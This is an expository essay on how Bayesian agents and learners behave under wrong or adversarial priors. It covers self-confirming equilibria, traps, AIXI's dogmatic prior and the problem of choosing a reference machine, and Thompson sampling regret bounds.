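The size of the prior weight also matters far more for an agent than for a predictor. One measure of an agent's patience is 1/(1 − γ), the total weight of all rounds when the present one counts 1. For the agent to try the risky arm, this number has to be at least about 310 when the good hypothesis has a weight of one in a hundred, and about 3.2 million when it has a weight of one in a million. Making the weight ten thousand times smaller therefore triples the time a predictor needs to correct the prior, but multiplies the patience an agent needs by about ten thousand.

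### Beliefs that confirm themselves

This agent is stuck in what economists call a self-confirming equilibrium. Battigalli and Lanzani (2024), in *A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control*, define it by two conditions. First, the action must maximize the immediate expected payoff given the agent's belief. Second, every hypothesis to which the belief gives positive weight must predict the true distribution of observations for that action. The hypotheses' predictions for other actions may differ to any degree.

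The second condition explains why the belief does not change. Battigalli and Lanzani show that an agent's weights remain constant under an action exactly when all the hypotheses that still have positive weight make the same predictions for that action. They also show that the weights of a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth converge to such a state with probability one, by the same kind of martingale argument as for predictors. This result covers problems with finitely many actions and hypotheses and independent draws from a fixed distribution. If the limiting belief has a unique best action, the agent's choices converge to that action. The agent that never tries the good arm is therefore in a self-confirming equilibrium, as is an agent that has learned the truth and acts on it.

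An agent that overrates an action finds out by taking it, but it may never learn that it has underrated an action it avoids. In Battigalli and Lanzani's example, a safe action always gives a reward of 2, and a risky one gives either 3 or nothing. The agent doesn't know whether the chance of getting 3 is one half, which makes the safe action better, or five sixths, which makes the risky one better. If the agent starts with the risky action and the chance is really one half, it will switch to the safe action after finitely many rounds with probability one. That is the right choice, though the agent never becomes certain that the risky action is worse. If the chance is really five sixths, enough bad luck early on can also make it switch, and after that it receives no more evidence about the risky action.

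### Sound priors can fail too

Part of the problem arises even without a bad prior. Suppose the agent in the two-arm example gives equal weight to the two hypotheses about the risky arm and has a discount factor of 0.9. It expects 0.65 from the risky arm and pulls it immediately. It stops when the weight of the good hypothesis drops below about 0.16, which happens if the first two pulls both fail. If the arm is good, the agent still abandons it forever about one time in seven.

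Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, found this effect in the problem of a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price. Each price is an arm, and each customer either buys or doesn't. According to *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), Rothschild showed that a seller who follows the optimal policy is not, in general, certain to learn the true demand eventually. The literature calls this incomplete learning.

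Rothschild's seller could choose only from a finite set of prices, but incomplete learning can also occur without that restriction. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) treats a much wider range of problems with discounting. It shows that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but the limit need not be concentrated on the truth. Whether it is optimal for the agent to learn everything depends on the problem.

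Harrison and colleagues give an example in which a reasonable belief stops a seller from learning. The seller can charge any price p between 0.5 and 1.5. The probability of a sale is 1.4 − 0.9p under one hypothesis and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other, so the best price is about 0.78 in the first case and 1.33 in the second. If the seller gives the second hypothesis a weight of two thirds and always maximises the expected revenue from the next customer, it will charge exactly 1. At that price, a sale has a probability of one half under both hypotheses, so the weights never change and the seller keeps charging 1. It forgoes about 8 per cent of its possible revenue if the first hypothesis is true and 6 per cent if the second is.

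This seller is short-sighted, which is common in commercial pricing. But Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that, for some pairs of demand lines, even a seller who plans optimally over an infinite future has a positive probability of getting stuck at the uninformative price.

These results depend on discounting, which limits the total value of anything the agent could learn, so a sure loss of reward today outweighs a small enough chance of learning something useful. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that Brezzi and Lai extended Rothschild's result to discounted bandits more generally in 2000, while Kelly proved in 1981 that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to complete learning.

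Laurent Orseau proved a stronger result, that agents with very broad priors eventually stop exploring for good in some environments. Leike retells the argument. Imagine an environment in which a familiar action gives a reward of ½ in every round, while an exploratory action leads to a stretch without rewards that lasts for nearly the whole of the agent's effective horizon. Suppose the agent explored infinitely often. Each time it began exploring, the true value of its policy would be close to zero, and by on-policy convergence the agent's own estimate would eventually be close to zero too. But the true environment keeps at least its initial weight w in the agent's beliefs, so the agent expects at least w/2 from sticking with the familiar action. It would therefore prefer not to explore, which contradicts the supposition.

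A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards the exploratory action pays 1 in every round. The agent cannot tell the two apart, and from then on its regret is ½. Orseau calls this the good enough effect. It affects every Bayes-optimal policy whose prior gives positive weight to all computable environments, however sensible the weights are.

### What a wrong prior adds

The agent with even weights gave up on the risky arm only after seeing it fail. It ran a known risk of being misled by bad luck, but if the arm really was equally likely to be good or bad, no policy would earn more on average. The agent with the 99-to-1 prior never tries the risky arm, so it always misses out on a good one, instead of one time in seven.

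The agent also greatly underestimates its loss. *Bayesian regret* is the average of a policy's regret over all the environments in the prior, weighted by the prior. Always pulling the safe arm has a regret of 0.2 if the risky arm is good and none if it is bad, so its Bayesian regret under the 99-to-1 prior is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The agent accepts this small expected loss, but its real loss is a hundred times larger. In general, since regret is never negative, a policy's regret in the true environment is at most its Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior weight, w(μ). The corresponding bound for a predictor contains only the logarithm of 1/w(μ).

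A large enough discount factor γ overcomes even a very small weight. At γ = 0.999, the agent with the 99-to-1 prior tries the risky arm, although it still gives up on a good arm about 22 per cent of the time. At γ = 0.9999, this falls to about 2 per cent.

### Traps

Patience doesn't help when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose an agent must begin by going through one of two doors, which then locks behind it. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the right door to 0. In another, the rewards are swapped. Apart from the doors, the two environments look the same.

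A policy can only choose some probability q of going left. Ignoring the first round, its regret is 1 − q in the first environment and q in the second. These add up to 1, so the regret is at least ½ in at least one of the environments. This holds for every policy and discount factor, because the agent has to choose before it has seen anything and the wrong door is a trap.

Learning theorists use such examples to show the limits of what they can require of an agent. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls a class of environments learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, whose expected regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. The policy for a given γ must be the same for all environments, since the agent doesn't know which one it is in. As γ grows, the agent has more time to explore, because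 the early rounds make up a smaller share of the total. The two-door class is not learnable, because every policy has an expected regret of at least ½ in at least one of the two environments.

Every class of bandits is learnable. For a finite class, an agent can play the arm with the best average so far and keep trying the others, but less and less often. By the law of large numbers, it eventually identifies the best arm, and the reward it loses to the trials becomes negligible. The result extends to countable classes, because a countable class is learnable whenever all its finite subsets are. Environments with finitely many hidden states are also learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other. As a rule of thumb, a class is learnable if no short series of mistakes loses much reward in any of its environments.

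Bayes-optimal policies learn in this sense on a countable learnable class, as long as every environment has positive prior weight. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies has regret that goes to zero in each environment, so its Bayesian regret, the average weighted by the prior, also goes to zero. Bayes-optimal policies have the lowest Bayesian regret, so theirs goes to zero too. Their regret in the true environment μ is at most their Bayesian regret divided by the prior weight w(μ), so it also goes to zero. Rothschild's seller can still fail to learn because the seller's discount factor is fixed, while this definition lets γ approach 1.

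The class of all computable environments contains both versions of the two doors, so it isn't learnable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy's overview of the research programme of that name, uses such a pair to show that AIXI has no regret bound for this class. Kosoy adds that traps are especially hard to avoid around other agents, because other agents remember what has happened. With traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, which roughly means that no efficient general method is likely to exist. This holds even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

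### Too little evidence, or too late

The agent with two arms and the agent with two doors both end up with a poor reward, but for different reasons. The first never learns that the risky arm is good. If it pulled that arm often enough, perhaps because its designer had made it explore, it would find out and could earn 0.8 a round from then on. The agent that goes through the wrong door learns at once which environment it is in, and its beliefs from then on are entirely correct, but it can no longer use them to increase its reward.

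An option can also take a very long time to find even if it remains open. Kosoy describes an environment in which the agent earns a reward only after typing in the right password, one binary digit at a time. After a wrong attempt the agent starts again, so there is no trap. Suppose the password has 20 digits, and the agent's prior treats all of the roughly one million possibilities as equally likely. A predictor that watched someone type the correct password would lose 20 bits in total and then know it. The agent has to guess, and a wrong guess rules out only one possibility, so on average it needs about half a million attempts. It needs this many even though the class of such environments is learnable and the prior favors no password over another. Kosoy uses the example to show that regret can't be bounded by a formula that grows only moderately with the complexity of the environment and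 the time needed to get from one state to another.

The two problems also interact, because an agent may avoid an action when its prior gives weight to a trap that doesn't exist. If the prior gives enough weight to environments in which opening a certain door leads to zero reward forever, the Bayes-optimal policy is to leave the door shut. While the door stays shut, those environments predict the same observations as the true one, so their weight never falls. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gives this kind of weight to environments in which any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever.

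## How badly can a Bayes-optimal agent behave under a bad prior?

A Bayes-optimal agent can behave about as badly as any computable policy. Leike and Hutter proved this for AIXI in 2015, mainly with the dogmatic prior. This prior gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it has a grain of truth in any of them. An agent with this prior can still follow a useless policy forever, while a predictor with the same prior would lose only a few bits.

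### A threat the agent never tests

Start with an ordinary mixture ξ over all computable environments, such as AIXI's, and choose any policy π that a program can carry out. It can be a pointless one, such as always pressing the same button. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. From the agent's first departure onwards, ν pays zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The dogmatic prior mixes the two:

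ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. (Strictly, the class of environments here is slightly larger than the computable ones, and it contains both ξ and ν.) Every environment keeps at least a share ε/2 of the weight it had in ξ, so none drops to zero. The two weights add up to less than one, which the theory allows. Only their ratio affects the agent's choices.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and its history is h. Since ν copies ξ under π, both gave h the same probability, ν(h) = ξ(h). The posterior weight of ν is therefore

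½ · ν(h) / (½ · ν(h) + (ε/2) · ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε),

and the posterior weight of ξ is ε/(1 + ε). Neither depends on h. With ε = 0.1, the agent gives ν a probability of 0.909 at the start, and it still gives it 0.909 after a million rounds of obedience.

If the agent departs from π, it expects no reward from ν and at most 1 from ξ, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or 0.091 when ε = 0.1. If it keeps following π, both components predict the same rewards, so following is worth V(π, ξ), the value of π in the ordinary mixture. The agent therefore follows π whenever that value is above 0.1. By the general theorem, for any computable π and any ε, some prior of this kind makes π's action the only optimal one on every history that follows π and leaves V(π, ξ) above ε.

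In the earlier two-arm problem, let π be the policy of always pulling the safe arm, which pays 0.6. By on-policy convergence, the dogmatic agent comes to value π at about 0.6, far above 0.091, the most it could expect from the risky arm. The agent with the 99-to-1 prior did try the risky arm once its discount factor was high enough, but a higher discount factor doesn't change the dogmatic agent's choice, because zero reward forever is worth zero at any discount factor. The loss can also be much larger. If π pays 0.2 in the true environment and another action would pay 1, the agent can keep collecting 0.2 indefinitely.

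In the LessWrong discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one commenter lets π be the policy of printing "I am stupid" in every round, and puts nearly all the prior weight on an environment that gives zero reward forever after any other output. The agent prints the sentence and sees what it expected, so it has no reason to change its beliefs.

Leike later gave a version of the prior in which every environment has a twin that behaves identically under π but turns into hell after any departure from π. As the agent follows π, weight moves from false environments to the true one, and from their twins to the true one's twin. The ratio of the true environment's weight to its twin's never changes, so the agent never learns that departing wouldn't lead to hell, and it keeps following π.

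### A few bits for a predictor

Suppose a predictor with the dogmatic prior watches someone else act. By dominance, ξ′ gives any observations at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ gives them. With ε = 0.1 this factor is 1/20, so whatever actions the predictor watches, its total log loss is at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, more than the ordinary mixture's. The upper bound on its extra loss relative to the truth is therefore only about 4.3 bits higher than the ordinary mixture's.

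While the person follows π, the two components make identical forecasts, so the dogma doesn't affect the predictor. Then the person tries something else and receives an ordinary reward. ν gave this reward probability zero, so Bayes' rule eliminates ν. The predictor loses about 3.5 bits in that round and from then on forecasts exactly as the ordinary mixture does. (The other 0.9 bits of the ceiling come from the two weights adding up to 0.55 instead of one.) The agent could get the same correction by departing from π once, but its prior leads it to expect a very bad result if it does.

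A smaller ε makes the agent follow π far more readily but adds very little to the predictor's loss. If ε is one in a million, the agent follows π for any expected return above one in a million, while the upper bound on the predictor's loss rises from 4.3 to about 21 bits.

### An agent paid to predict

A Bayes-optimal agent with a bad prior can behave badly even when its task is prediction. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that must predict the next bit of a sequence and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Let π be a policy that gets only every third bit right, and give the agent the dogmatic prior for π. Under this prior, following π has a long-run value of about 1/3, while departing from it has a value of at most 0.091. The agent therefore keeps following π and gets two bits in three wrong, though flipping a coin would get about half of them right.

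The agent's answers don't influence the sequence, and it can tell from each reward whether its last answer was right. It may well have all the evidence it needs to predict the sequence. When π outputs the wrong bit, the agent can be nearly certain that this answer will earn nothing. It gives that answer anyway, because it believes that it would probably get no later rewards if it gave the right one.

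Leike and Hutter point out that the problem disappears if the agent has a horizon of one step, so that it maximizes only the current round's reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an account of AIXI, explains that this horizon is enough for prediction because the reward in each round depends only on the current answer.

The one-step agent recovers from any prior with a grain of truth, at least when the sequence is deterministic. Let w be the prior weight of the true environment. The true environment always predicts a reward for the right bit, so at least w of the original weight does so in every round. If the agent names the wrong bit, at least as much weight must have predicted a reward for it. No reward comes, and Bayes' rule eliminates that weight. Each mistake therefore removes at least w of the original weight, which totals at most 1, so the agent makes at most 1/w mistakes.

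As shown earlier, a pure predictor makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes. With w = 0.01, that is six mistakes, compared with a hundred for the one-step agent. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 can shrink w by a factor of 20, which raises the one-step agent's limit to 2,000. That limit is still finite, whereas the long-horizon agent keeps making mistakes forever. The two agents can have the same prior and the same task, and differ only in that the long-horizon agent plans ahead and so takes into account the punishment it expects in later rounds under its prior.

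A one-step horizon works here because nothing the agent does has lasting effects. But in most other tasks, an agent that ignores the future would also ignore the benefits of learning, like the seller who keeps charging an uninformative price.

### Priors under which no action matters

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m rounds. Suppose the agent has two buttons. In its prior, a hidden string of m bits determines in which rounds the buttons' functions are swapped, and all 2^m strings are equally likely. Whichever button the agent presses, either function is equally likely to take effect. Each bit applies to a single round and is independent of the others, so learning whether the buttons were swapped in one round doesn't help the agent predict the next. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, which makes them all Bayes-optimal,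 and the agent's behavior depends on how it breaks ties.

To turn this into a universal prior, Leike and Hutter change the machine that runs the programs. The new machine reads the first m bits of each program as the hidden string and runs the rest on the ordinary machine.

This example is weaker evidence than the dogmatic prior. Every program is now m bits longer, so a predictor's ceiling also rises by m bits, which over a lifetime of m rounds guarantees nothing better than guessing. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that Solomonoff induction has an analogous problem, since its limit on mistakes is uninformative for the first m symbols when the shortest program has more than m bits. The prior also depends on the agent's lifetime. An agent that lived longer would care about the rounds after the swapping stops, when its actions would matter again.

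Leike adds the Gödel prior, which is aimed at AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI. AIXItl acts only on programs that it can prove never overstate the reward they will bring. Leike's machine searches for a contradiction in arithmetic alongside every program, and would output an impossible value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine computes exactly what the ordinary one does. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any program and never has one to act on. AIXItl fails because it requires proofs, which has little to do with the weights, and a predictor using this machine would predict just as well as before because all the probabilities are the same.

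### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it does across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν.

This sum equals V(π, ξ), the value of π in the mixture, which a Bayes-optimal agent maximises. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. *From AGI to ASI* describes this as the sense in which AIXI is optimal: other agents may do better in particular environments, but none has a higher expected reward under the universal prior.

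The result changes if the agent and the test use different priors. Leike and Hutter first show that a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy π almost perfectly. Let k be the agent's effective horizon, the number of rounds after which at most one per cent of the total discount weight remains. Only finitely many histories have length at most k, and the ordinary mixture gives π a positive value after each of them. The agent follows π as long as this value stays above the prior's threshold ε. If ε is below the smallest of these values, then whatever the environment, the agent follows π for all k rounds and its value differs from π's by less than 0.01.

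Now let π be a terrible policy. A version of AIXI that minimises expected reward gets the lowest possible score. This agent is incomputable, but a program that stores the agent's first k moves in a table can score almost as badly. With the dogmatic prior for that program, AIXI also scores close to the minimum on the original test.

AIXI can also be made to score badly by changing the test instead of the agent. The test can put nearly all its weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while every policy that starts differently scores close to 1. Similarly, for every computable policy π, including one that does nothing, there is a universal prior under which π scores close to the maximum. This follows from the imitation result, since under π's own dogmatic prior the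 best-scoring agent does almost exactly what π does.

The original proposal, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), acknowledges that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, but reports that the ordering of some simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, for any given environment, some reference machine makes every agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in that environment.

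AIXI was also known to be optimal in a sense that doesn't involve the prior's weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in one. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* showed that Bayes-optimal policies are Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

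To prove that every policy π is Pareto optimal in the class of computable environments, suppose some policy σ were at least as good as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then σ and π must choose different actions after some history. The class contains an environment that reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. π does better than σ in this environment, which contradicts the supposition. Every policy has such "buddy environments", even the policy of always doing nothing. These environments have only finitely many states, so every policy is also Pareto optimal in much smaller classes.

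Asymptotic optimality is a more demanding standard, which requires the value of the agent's policy to converge to the optimal value in every environment of the class. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, had already proved that AIXI can fall short of such a standard, and extended the result to agents with infinite horizons and to every static prior. The reason is the good enough effect described earlier. Under Orseau's result, the agent may still do a great deal of useful exploration before it stops, whereas a dogmatic prior can prevent even one exploratory action.

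Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike considers that claim seriously challenged, because every known optimality result for AIXI either holds for all policies or depends on the prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. It may still serve as a gold standard, but only once somebody has chosen the universal Turing machine that defines its prior. The dogmatic prior remains a standard counterexample, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses it to explain why AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour in general.

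### How an agent can escape

The threat of hell can stop working if following π comes to look nearly worthless, because deviating then becomes attractive on the small chance that ν is false. With ε = 0.1, the agent is certain to obey only as long as π's expected value under the ordinary mixture is above 0.1. Someone who controlled the rewards could therefore break the dogma by giving no reward for obedience. The commenter with the "I am stupid" example doubts that this would always work in practice, because if ε is small enough, an occasional accidental reward may keep the agent obedient.

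An agent can also escape if its prior contains no hells. The simple textbook environments described earlier, in which only the latest observation matters and no mistake is permanent, are called ergodic Markov decision processes. Hutter proved that a Bayes-optimal agent eventually acts optimally in all of them if its prior covers only such environments and its effective horizon grows without limit. Leike explains why the horizon matters. In an ergodic environment with finitely many states, the agent can explore everything to a given level of confidence in a fixed number of steps. As the horizon grows, those steps take up a shrinking share of it, so the agent eventually loses almost none of its reward by exploring.

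The result fails under geometric discounting because the agent's horizon stays the same length. Under a bad prior, such an agent can believe it risks a stretch of zero reward longer than its horizon, which is about as bad for it as a permanent one. A discount that falls off as 1/t², where t counts rounds since the start, meets the condition because the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age.

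The condition on the prior is strong. AIXI can get stuck even in an ergodic environment, because its prior covers all computable environments, including some that contain hells. Leike and Hutter note that a dogmatic prior can keep it in any loop of states, or on any arm of a bandit, that yields a non-zero expected reward. To rule this out, the designer has to know in advance that every mistake is reversible and build that knowledge into the prior. Agents such as BayesExp instead add exploration that the prior alone would not recommend.

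### Would anyone choose such a prior?

One objection to these results is that nobody would use such a prior. A participant in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* says that the example gives hell an unnaturally high probability by construction. Another argues that the agent does nothing wrong, because if it has good reason to believe that any departure will probably lead to hell, it is right not to test that belief.

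Bayes-optimality guarantees good decisions only when they are evaluated under the agent's prior. If the agent never tests its beliefs, how well it behaves depends on the beliefs it starts with, which makes the choice of prior more important.

Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines behind their priors are unnatural, but they ask what makes a machine natural. *From AGI to ASI* defends the preference for simple environments as mathematically motivated from first principles, but those principles do not determine which machine to use to measure simplicity. For a predictor, the invariance theorem limits the effect of that choice to a fixed number of bits. No such theorem can hold for AIXI.

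One proposal is to accept a machine only if it and some ordinary reference machine can run each other's programs with short translators, or compilers. Leike and Hutter calculated upper limits on the length of these compilers for their two priors, and Leike added the Gödel prior:

| Prior | Bits needed to run the bad machine on the ordinary one | Bits needed to run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
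|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(arithmetic) + constant | 0 |

Here K(π) is the length of the shortest program for π on the ordinary machine U, and K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U can simulate itself. The proposal excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because one of the compilers needs m bits, but it does little to exclude the dogmatic prior. If π is the policy of always pressing the left button and ε is 0.1, then K(π) and K(ε) are small, and the compiler in the other direction needs only four bits. A machine that makes AIXI press the left button forever can therefore be very close to an ordinary one, as measured by the lengths of the compilers. Leike and Hutter also object that the proposal needs a reference machine to start with, so it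 only moves the problem to the choice of that machine.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to do without a reference machine. His example of a bad machine has a string of a million random bits built into it. It prints the string when given the one-bit program 0 and behaves like an ordinary machine on any program that begins with 1. The string has a probability of around 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary machine but at least a half on the bad one. The bad machine can emulate the ordinary one with a single extra bit, whereas the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the bad one. This suggests that unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to emulate.

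To measure how natural each universal machine is, Müller imagined a random walk over all of them. At each step, the walk feeds a random bit to the current machine and moves to whichever machine the current one then emulates, as long as that machine is also universal. The measure would be the share of time the walk spent at each machine, but the walk never settles into a stable pattern. There is an infinite chain of machines, each of which emulates the next with a probability that rapidly approaches one, so the walk can follow the chain forever. Müller compares these machines to a computer virus because each one emulates many slightly modified copies of itself.

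Müller also has a more general reason to think that any such attempt will fail. One can systematically rename a machine's outputs, and the theory of computation provides no basis for choosing the right set of names. Some restricted families of machines do have a stable distribution, but renaming their outputs gives another family that is an equally justified choice.

Even if a test based on ease of emulation had succeeded, it might not have settled the matter for agents. Müller's bad machine is hard to emulate because it contains a million arbitrary bits. A dogmatic machine for a simple policy contains hardly any arbitrary information, so the test might well accept it.

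In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) propose symmetry between rewards and punishments as a desirable property of the machine. They allow negative rewards and require the machine to treat every environment as being as complex as its mirror image, in which all rewards have the opposite sign. They show how to convert any machine into one that meets this condition, by starting each program with a keyword that determines whether to flip the rewards. An agent that ignores rewards then has an intelligence score of zero, which seems reasonable. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also treats symmetry as a candidate, but acknowledges that intrinsically desirable properties have been hard to find.

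However, symmetry doesn't exclude dogmatic priors. Suppose that in one environment the first reward is positive and any later departure from π brings the lowest possible rewards from then on. In its mirror image, the first reward is negative and a departure brings the highest possible rewards. A symmetric machine must give both environments the same weight, so the possible punishment and reward for departing from π initially cancel out. But a positive first reward rules out the mirror image, so the possible punishment is no longer offset.

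Some experimental evidence supports the view that ordinary machines are harmless. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the Legg–Hutter score into a practical test by sampling random programs for a simple machine based on the minimal programming language BF. Agents expected to be more intelligent scored higher, and small changes to the machine made no qualitative difference. BF was the first and only machine tried, which is encouraging because nobody searched for one that worked. Still, this is a single result, and it concerns how agents score on a machine, not how AIXI would behave with a prior based on BF.

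Several people on the forum suspected that an ordinary language such as C++ would avoid the problem, but admitted they had no proof. A rough argument supports them. In an ordinary language, a program that gives a reward of 0 after a departure from π is about as long as one that gives a reward of 1 after the same departure. The prior should therefore give the two programs similar weights, and an agent that earns a middling reward would have about as much to gain as to lose by departing from π.

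The balance fails when the agent already earns close to the maximum, because a promise can then add very little while a threat can take away nearly everything. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses this effect as a safety measure. Its agent has an open-minded prior and a very low minimum reward. The agent can't rule out that an event that has never happened before will bring the minimum reward from then on, which lowers the value of every course of action that leads to something new.

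Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the minimum reward is −10,000, and the agent assigns probability 0.001 to the hypothesis that some new action brings the minimum forever. Even if the action would otherwise bring a reward of 1 in every round, its expected reward is about −9 per round, so the agent prefers any familiar action. If the worst possibility is bad enough, any prior that gives every possibility some weight can cause this, even if nobody has rigged the weights.

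## What does a slightly wrong prior cost a learner that explores?

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when it believes exploring is worthwhile, so a bad prior can stop it from ever learning. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, explores more readily. In each round, the learner draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and plays the action that is best under it. It therefore chooses each action with the probability it assigns to that action being the best.

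Most of the theory concerns bandit problems, which contain no traps. Theorists usually add up the rewards over a fixed number of rounds, T, without discounting. Regret is then the total reward lost compared with always playing the best arm.

### Exploring by lottery

In the earlier example, a safe arm gives a reward of 0.6, a risky arm really gives 0.8 on average, and the prior puts a weight of only 0.01 on the truth. A Bayes-optimal agent with this prior never tries the risky arm unless it is very patient. Thompson sampling tries it with probability 0.01 in each round until the first risky pull, because safe pulls leave the weights unchanged. That first pull comes after 99 safe rounds on average. Each of those rounds loses 0.2 in expected reward, for a total of about 20.

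If the first risky pull succeeds, the average wait for the next one falls to about 62 safe rounds. If it fails, the wait rises to about 248. The arm succeeds four times in five, so the average over both cases is again 99. In a typical run the waits soon shrink, and the odds reach even after about 24 risky pulls, as they did for the predictor. But a few unlucky runs have such long waits that the average never falls. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) proves more generally that the expected value of one divided by the truth's posterior weight stays constant, and uses this result in much of its analysis.

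The learner eventually recovers because it never entirely stops trying the risky arm. The remaining question is how much reward it loses before then.

Thompson sampling does well when its prior is correct, meaning that the environment is drawn from that prior. Sellke and Valiant (2026) prove in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* that, if the arms are independent under the prior, it pulls arms other than the best one at most twice as often, on average, as any other policy. Even a very vague prior does little harm if it is correct. For a class of problems with Gaussian priors and noise, *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) shows that a wider prior mainly adds a one-time loss from initial exploration.

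Like Bayesian regret, these guarantees are averages over the prior, so they barely limit mistakes in environments to which the prior gives low probability. With the 99-to-1 prior and 10,000 rounds, always playing safe makes 100 mistakes on average, so Thompson sampling makes at most 200 on average. That would still allow 20,000 mistakes in the 1% of cases where the risky arm is good, which is more than the number of rounds. Newer work often still assumes a correct prior, including the analysis in *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026).

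### A small weight on the truth

Liu and Li study how the regret of Thompson sampling depends on p, the prior weight on the true model. They solve the case of two actions and two models, where a model specifies the reward distribution of each action. If p is small, the worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p). If p is close to one, it is of order √((1 − p)T), which goes to zero as p approaches one. They prove matching lower bounds for both cases.

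A rough calculation explains the first rate. Suppose one arm has a mean reward of ½ under both models, while the other has a mean reward of ½ + Δ under the true model and ½ − Δ under the false one. Only pulls of the second arm provide evidence, and each provides an amount of order Δ². The learner needs around 1/Δ² such pulls to identify the true model, but at first it makes only one every 1/p rounds. Learning therefore takes around 1/(pΔ²) rounds, and the learner loses Δ in expected reward in each, for a total loss of around 1/(pΔ).

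A smaller gap makes the total larger, because the models are harder to tell apart, but the learner can't lose more than TΔ in T rounds. The two limits are equal, at about √(T/p), when Δ is about 1/√(pT). Liu and Li's hard example has a gap of this size.

The theorems establish the rate at which regret grows, but their constants are too far apart to give a useful estimate of the loss. The proved lower bound is about √(T/p)/238, and the upper bound is at least 1,490√(T/p). Simulations support the rate. Liu and Li ran Thompson sampling for 10,000 rounds with a gap of 0.05 and values of p from 0.001 to 0.1, averaging 2,000 runs per setting. Regret grew almost in proportion to 1/√p. It grew at the same rate with five models, although the best proved upper bound for more than two models is weaker, of order (√T)/p when p is small.

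When p falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, √(T/p) grows a hundredfold. The predictor's limit of ln(1/p) only triples, while the patience a Bayes-optimal agent needs grows about ten-thousandfold. Thompson sampling is thus much less sensitive to a small weight than the Bayes-optimal agent, but far more sensitive than a predictor. The lower bound holds only for runs of at least 1/p rounds. In a much shorter run, the learner will probably never draw the true model.

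### A small error across many tasks

Simchowitz and colleagues study learners that face many short tasks, such as a news site that has only a few chances to recommend something to each new reader. Suppose that the site's prior is at a total variation distance of ε from the right one, the true distribution of readers. Over H rounds, the expected total rewards of Thompson sampling under the two priors differ by at most

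2 · H² · B · ε,

where B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two arms.

For H = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 20 out of a possible 100, which is large for an error of 0.1%. For H = 1,000, the formula gives 2,000, which is more than the 1,000 the learner could lose.

The proof bounds the distance between the wrong posterior and the right one. This distance may be large after some histories, but its average over the histories that actually arise is at most 2ε, or 0.002 here. Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from the posterior, so the wrong prior changes its action with probability at most 0.002 in each round, and at most 0.2 over 100 rounds. Even if one changed action could lose the reward from all 100 rounds, the expected loss would be at most 0.2 × 100 = 20.

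The H² comes from supposing that one changed action ruins everything, and Simchowitz and colleagues show that it is necessary in the worst case. When there are far more arms than rounds and ε is much smaller than 1/H, some pairs of priors lead to a loss of about H²ε/2, which is about 5 with the numbers above. They hope that a finer analysis will give better bounds for particular families of priors.

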